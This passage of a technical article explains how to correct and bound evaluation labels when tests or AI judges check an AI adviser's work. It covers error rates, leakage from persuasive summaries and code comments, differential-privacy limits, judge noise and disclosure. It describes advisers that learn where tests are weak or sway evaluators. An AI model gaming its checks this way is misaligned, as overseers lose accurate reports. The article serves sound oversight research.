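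Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a lower variance than the error-rate correction. But it requires the inspected jobs to resemble the others. Suppose the inspections date from last year, when 80% of migrations were sound and the tests would have passed 82% of all migrations. Prediction-powered inference would subtract the 2-point difference from this year's 69% pass rate and give 67%. The error-rate correction still gives 60%, as long as the tests make mistakes at the same rates as before. A requester can avoid choosing between these assumptions by inspecting a random sample of current jobs.

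### Borrowed error rates

Reusing one adviser's error rates for another saves inspections but can reverse their ranking. Suppose the tests pass 95% of sound work from either adviser, but 30% of adviser A's faulty work and 50% of adviser B's, because B has learned where the tests are weak. A's work is sound 60% of the time and B's only 50%. The tests then pass 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 72.5% of B's work. Correcting that figure with A's error rates gives an estimate that 65% of B's work is sound, so B appears 5 points better than A when it is actually 10 points worse.

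Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a reversal of this kind with real models. Two AI judges marked biology answers from two models, and both were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. In one comparison that used the same judge error rates for both models, the corrected estimate favoured the less accurate model with high confidence. The error grows as the correction's divisor (0.65 in the running example) gets smaller. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's divisor and the difference between the two.

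Correcting for a label's errors may require assuming that error rates measured on one kind of case also apply to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points from different reviewers were similar, across 65,704 pairs. On a labelled sample, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers corrected their figures for these errors and obtained intervals by recalculating the corrected figures 10,000 times, varying both the papers and the error rates. But the labelled sample contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, so the researchers had to assume the same error rates for those pairs.

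A low reported fault rate can hide a much higher true rate. If a monitor catches one fault in five and raises no false alarms, a reported rate of 2% implies a true rate of 10%. A reported rate of zero may mean only that the monitor misses most faults. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge with roughly this catch rate, and warns that the catch rate and the reported fault rate must count the same thing. The paper's own catch rate counted patterns of failure, while the reported rate counted single conversation turns, so combining them gives only a rough illustration.

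A requester can also adjust a contract's pass mark for known errors. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a formula that converts a limit on true failures into a limit on recorded failures. If the requester will tolerate 10% faulty work, and the tests fail 70% of faulty work and 5% of sound work, the equivalent limit on failed tests is 0.05 + 0.65 × 0.10 = 11.5%. A limit of 10% on failed tests would reject an adviser that just meets the standard.

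### Testing for influence

To test for influence, a designer holds the work, the decision and the outside evidence fixed and changes only what the adviser wrote about the work. Della Penna suggests varying, redacting or replacing the adviser's report and comparing the labels with those from a procedure that never sees it. *Gaming the Judge* ran this kind of test by rewriting agents' reasoning while leaving their actions unchanged.

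The work itself can contain claims about how it was done. For example, a code comment saying "rollback tested on a full copy" is part of the migration's files, but it can influence an AI evaluator in the same way as a sentence in a summary. The designer should therefore also prepare a version without the comments and change descriptions.

Suppose an evaluator judges one borderline migration 400 times with the adviser's summary and 400 times without it, and passes it 62% of the time with the summary and 50% without. The difference is 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 19. Leakage is the largest gap between the working label and the reference label. If the announced procedure excludes the summary, leakage is at least an estimated 0.12, and the low end of the interval supports a minimum of about 0.05.

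The result is informative even if the announced procedure is something else, such as an audit that nobody has run. If two sets of labels are 0.12 apart, at least one of them must be 0.06 or more from any reference, so leakage is at least half the measured difference.

Averages across many migrations can hide a summary's influence on the label. If a confident summary raises the chance of a pass by 0.2 on half of the migrations and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half, the overall pass rate doesn't change, but leakage is at least 0.2. The designer therefore has to compare labels for the same migration with different summaries. The designer should also rerun the evaluator with an identical summary, because some verdicts will change by chance.

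When the label is a written verdict or a set of scores, the designer can train a classifier to guess whether the evaluator saw the summary. Random guessing would be right half the time. If the classifier is right 56% of the time on new labels, the labels made with and without the summary are at least 2 × 0.56 − 1 = 0.12 apart.

These tests can show that leakage is at least a certain amount, but they can't set an upper limit. Suppose the designer tries 300 different summaries and none of them changes the verdict. If the adviser picked its wording at random from the same source, the designer could be 95% confident that its chance of changing the verdict was below about 1%. But an adviser chooses its wording and may find a phrase that nobody tried. A classifier that finds no difference is also inconclusive, because a better one might have found a difference. Having another model search for persuasive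 summaries makes the test harder to pass, but it doesn't give an upper limit either.

### An upper limit from the evaluator's design

An upper limit has to come from how the designer builds the evaluator. Della Penna uses differential privacy, a mathematical standard best known for limiting what published statistics reveal about any one person, to limit how much the label can reveal about the adviser's report. Replacing one report with any other can multiply the probability of any set of labels by at most e^δ, where δ is the privacy budget, so a budget of 0.1 allows a factor of about 1.105.

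Take as the reference the same evaluator reading a fixed placeholder instead of the report. If the real report makes a pass happen with probability *P*, the placeholder must make it happen with probability at least *P* × e^−δ. The gap is therefore at most *P* × (1 − e^−δ), and since *P* can't exceed 1,

ε ≤ 1 − e^−δ

A budget of 0.1 limits leakage to about 0.095. In the earlier example, honesty was guaranteed only if leakage stayed below 0.075, which would require a budget below about 0.078.

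Budgets also add up across the stages of an evaluation, even if a later stage depends on earlier results. Two stages with budgets of 0.1 each have a combined budget of 0.2, which limits leakage to about 0.18. Any finite budget rules out the earlier case in which each of two reviewers looked unbiased but their verdicts together revealed whether the adviser was honest.

The limit applies only to influence that enters through the report. It doesn't cover code comments that reach the evaluator with the work, unless the designer includes them in the protected input. It also doesn't cover a fixed bias, because the placeholder reference has the same bias.

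### Why random flips don't help

The simplest way to meet a budget is to flip the final verdict at random. The designer would have to flip 47.5% of verdicts to guarantee a budget of 0.1 for a pass-or-fail label whatever the evaluator does, since 0.525 / 0.475 ≈ 1.105. That would remove nearly all the information in the label.

Flipping also fails to improve the adviser's incentives when payment rewards agreement with the label. Consider again the adviser that earns 1 for a correct prediction and believes that its plan will fail with probability 0.625, which gives the honest report a lead of 0.25. If the requester announces that it will flip 10% of labels, predicting a fail earns

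0.9 × 0.625 + 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.60

and predicting a pass earns 0.40. The lead falls to 0.20, or 80% of its original size. If a persuasive summary used to raise the chance of a pass from 0.50 to 0.60, it now raises it from 0.50 to 0.58, so leakage also falls to 80% of its original size. In general, flipping a share *f* of labels multiplies both by 1 − 2*f*. The last column shows how far the requester would then have to raise its payments to outweigh an outside interest of 0.1.

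| Share of labels flipped | Honest report's lead, *m* | Leakage, ε | *m* − 2ε | Payments needed for the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | More than 2 times as large |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.04 | More than 2.5 times as large |
| 25% | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.025 | More than 4 times as large |
| 47.5% | 0.0125 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | More than 40 times as large |

The ratio of *m* to ε is 2.5 in every row. Flipping shrinks both *m* and ε but not the outside interest, so it makes the guarantee harder to achieve. Larger payments can at best restore the requester's original position, and each payment then depends more on luck.

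Randomness is useful if it weakens the summary's influence more than that of the other evidence. For example, a requester could let a model that reads the summary decide a random 10% of jobs and use tests that don't depend on it to decide the rest. Leakage would be at most 0.1, however persuasive the summary, and the test results would still count in full on the other 90%. Removing the summary from the evaluation adds no noise, though it may discard useful explanations. Della Penna leaves to future work exactly how much is lost by adding noise inside an evaluator.

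### Evaluators without an answer key

Measuring error rates requires some verdicts that the requester trusts. For work in a rare language or a new field, there may be none. In *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, de Wynter (2026) proposes the No-Data Algorithm, which tests an evaluator by challenging it rather than by checking its labels against known answers.

The evaluator receives an item and a list of yes-or-no criteria, and claims to know the right label. It must produce a second item that deserves the same label, and can't change that item once the challenge begins. A verifier then picks one of two checks at random. One tests whether parts of the two items meet each criterion in the same way, and the other tests whether the items have the same overall list of results. An evaluator that doesn't understand the task might prepare for one check, but not for both.

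According to de Wynter's proof, an evaluator that lacks the knowledge it claims passes *r* rounds with probability (1/4)^*r*, or about 1.6% for three rounds. This figure seems to assume that the evaluator's preparation often fails. An evaluator that could always prepare for a single check would pass each round half the time and all three rounds 12.5% of the time.

De Wynter tested the method on chatbot answers in West Frisian, using GPT-4.1 with different prompts as both evaluator and verifier. The evaluator met the challenges on about 87% of items when it knew the criteria, and on about 1% when it didn't. De Wynter had chosen the prompts using items with known labels, so the test still needed some labeled data.

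Passing the challenges is also weak evidence of accuracy. In an experiment with strings of zeros and ones, a simple classifier passed every challenge on the task it had learned but labelled only 62% of the strings correctly. The proof assumes that the right label depends only on the stated criteria and a rule for combining them. If the criteria for a migration omit rollback, an evaluator can pass every challenge and still approve an irreversible migration.

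### How much of the score comes from the judge?

A designer without trusted answers can still measure how much the scores depend on the judge. In the unreviewed preprint *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) proposes reporting this dependence with every AI-judged evaluation. The proposal draws on war games, where a referee must rule on actions that have no correct outcome.

Epstein reran AI judges on 378 actions from nine scripted games. For each action, a judge set the number a die roll had to reach. Epstein kept the rolls fixed, so any change in the outcome came from the judge. When the judge could only adjust a number from a rulebook, rerunning it changed 2.9% of outcomes for Opus 5 and 6.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the judge chose the number freely, those figures rose to 15.9% and 13.5%. Epstein calls the share of outcomes changed by a rerun the noise floor.

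Replacing one judge with the other under the free method changed 17.5% of outcomes, about 3 percentage points more than rerunning the same judge would. With nine games, that difference could be chance. A designer who compared the two judges without rerunning either might attribute the changes to the choice of model when they are mostly noise.

Epstein also calculated how much of the variation in the estimated chance of success came from each source. The choice of judge accounted for 1.0%, its interaction with the method for 5.6%, and the action itself for 34.0%. Most of the rest was unexplained. The 1.0% understates the judge's influence because the judges were about equally generous on average but disagreed over which actions should succeed. A panel of four judges similarly changed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes while raising the number of successes by only 8. The judge's share of the variation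 is therefore informative only alongside the noise floor.

A designer can limit the judge's effect by giving it a fixed share of the score. If automatic checks determine 85 points out of 100 and the judge determines 15, replacing the judge can move a score by at most 15 points, though that may still reverse a close ranking.

These figures don't measure whether the rulings were right, and a judge that always makes the same mistake has a noise floor of zero. Epstein hasn't yet tested whether grading AI work against a written rubric works like refereeing a game.

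### What a published label should state

Anyone who relies on a label needs enough information to correct it and to judge who could have influenced it. The table shows what a requester might publish with the migration's test results.

| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | Hidden tests, version 12, which the requester runs on its own machines; a crash counts as a fail |
| Error rates | Passes 95% of sound work (interval 91% to 99%) and 30% of faulty work (20% to 40%), from 200 random inspections of this adviser's jobs |
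| Who can alter each input | The requester's engineers can edit the tests; the adviser writes the code but can't reach the test machines; the tests don't read its summary |
| Audit rate | 30% of jobs, which a public lottery selects after delivery |
| Date | Tests last changed in March; inspections covered jobs from January to June |

If an AI judge supplies the label, Epstein would add the exact model version and settings, the software that calls the model, the rubric, the noise floor and the number of rulings behind each conclusion. One of the war game's findings depended on only 15 rulings, and the count behind it changed every time Epstein reran a judge. Epstein acknowledges that the experiment didn't record the model versions or settings.

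The date matters because measured error rates become unreliable when the requester edits the tests, a provider updates the judge model or an adviser learns where the tests are weak. Inspections should be repeated after any such change the requester knows about, and regular random inspections can reveal the others.

Publishing too much detail can make the label less reliable. Error rates broken down by requirement would show advisers that the tests never check rollback. The requester can instead publish the overall rates and give the breakdown only to its auditors.
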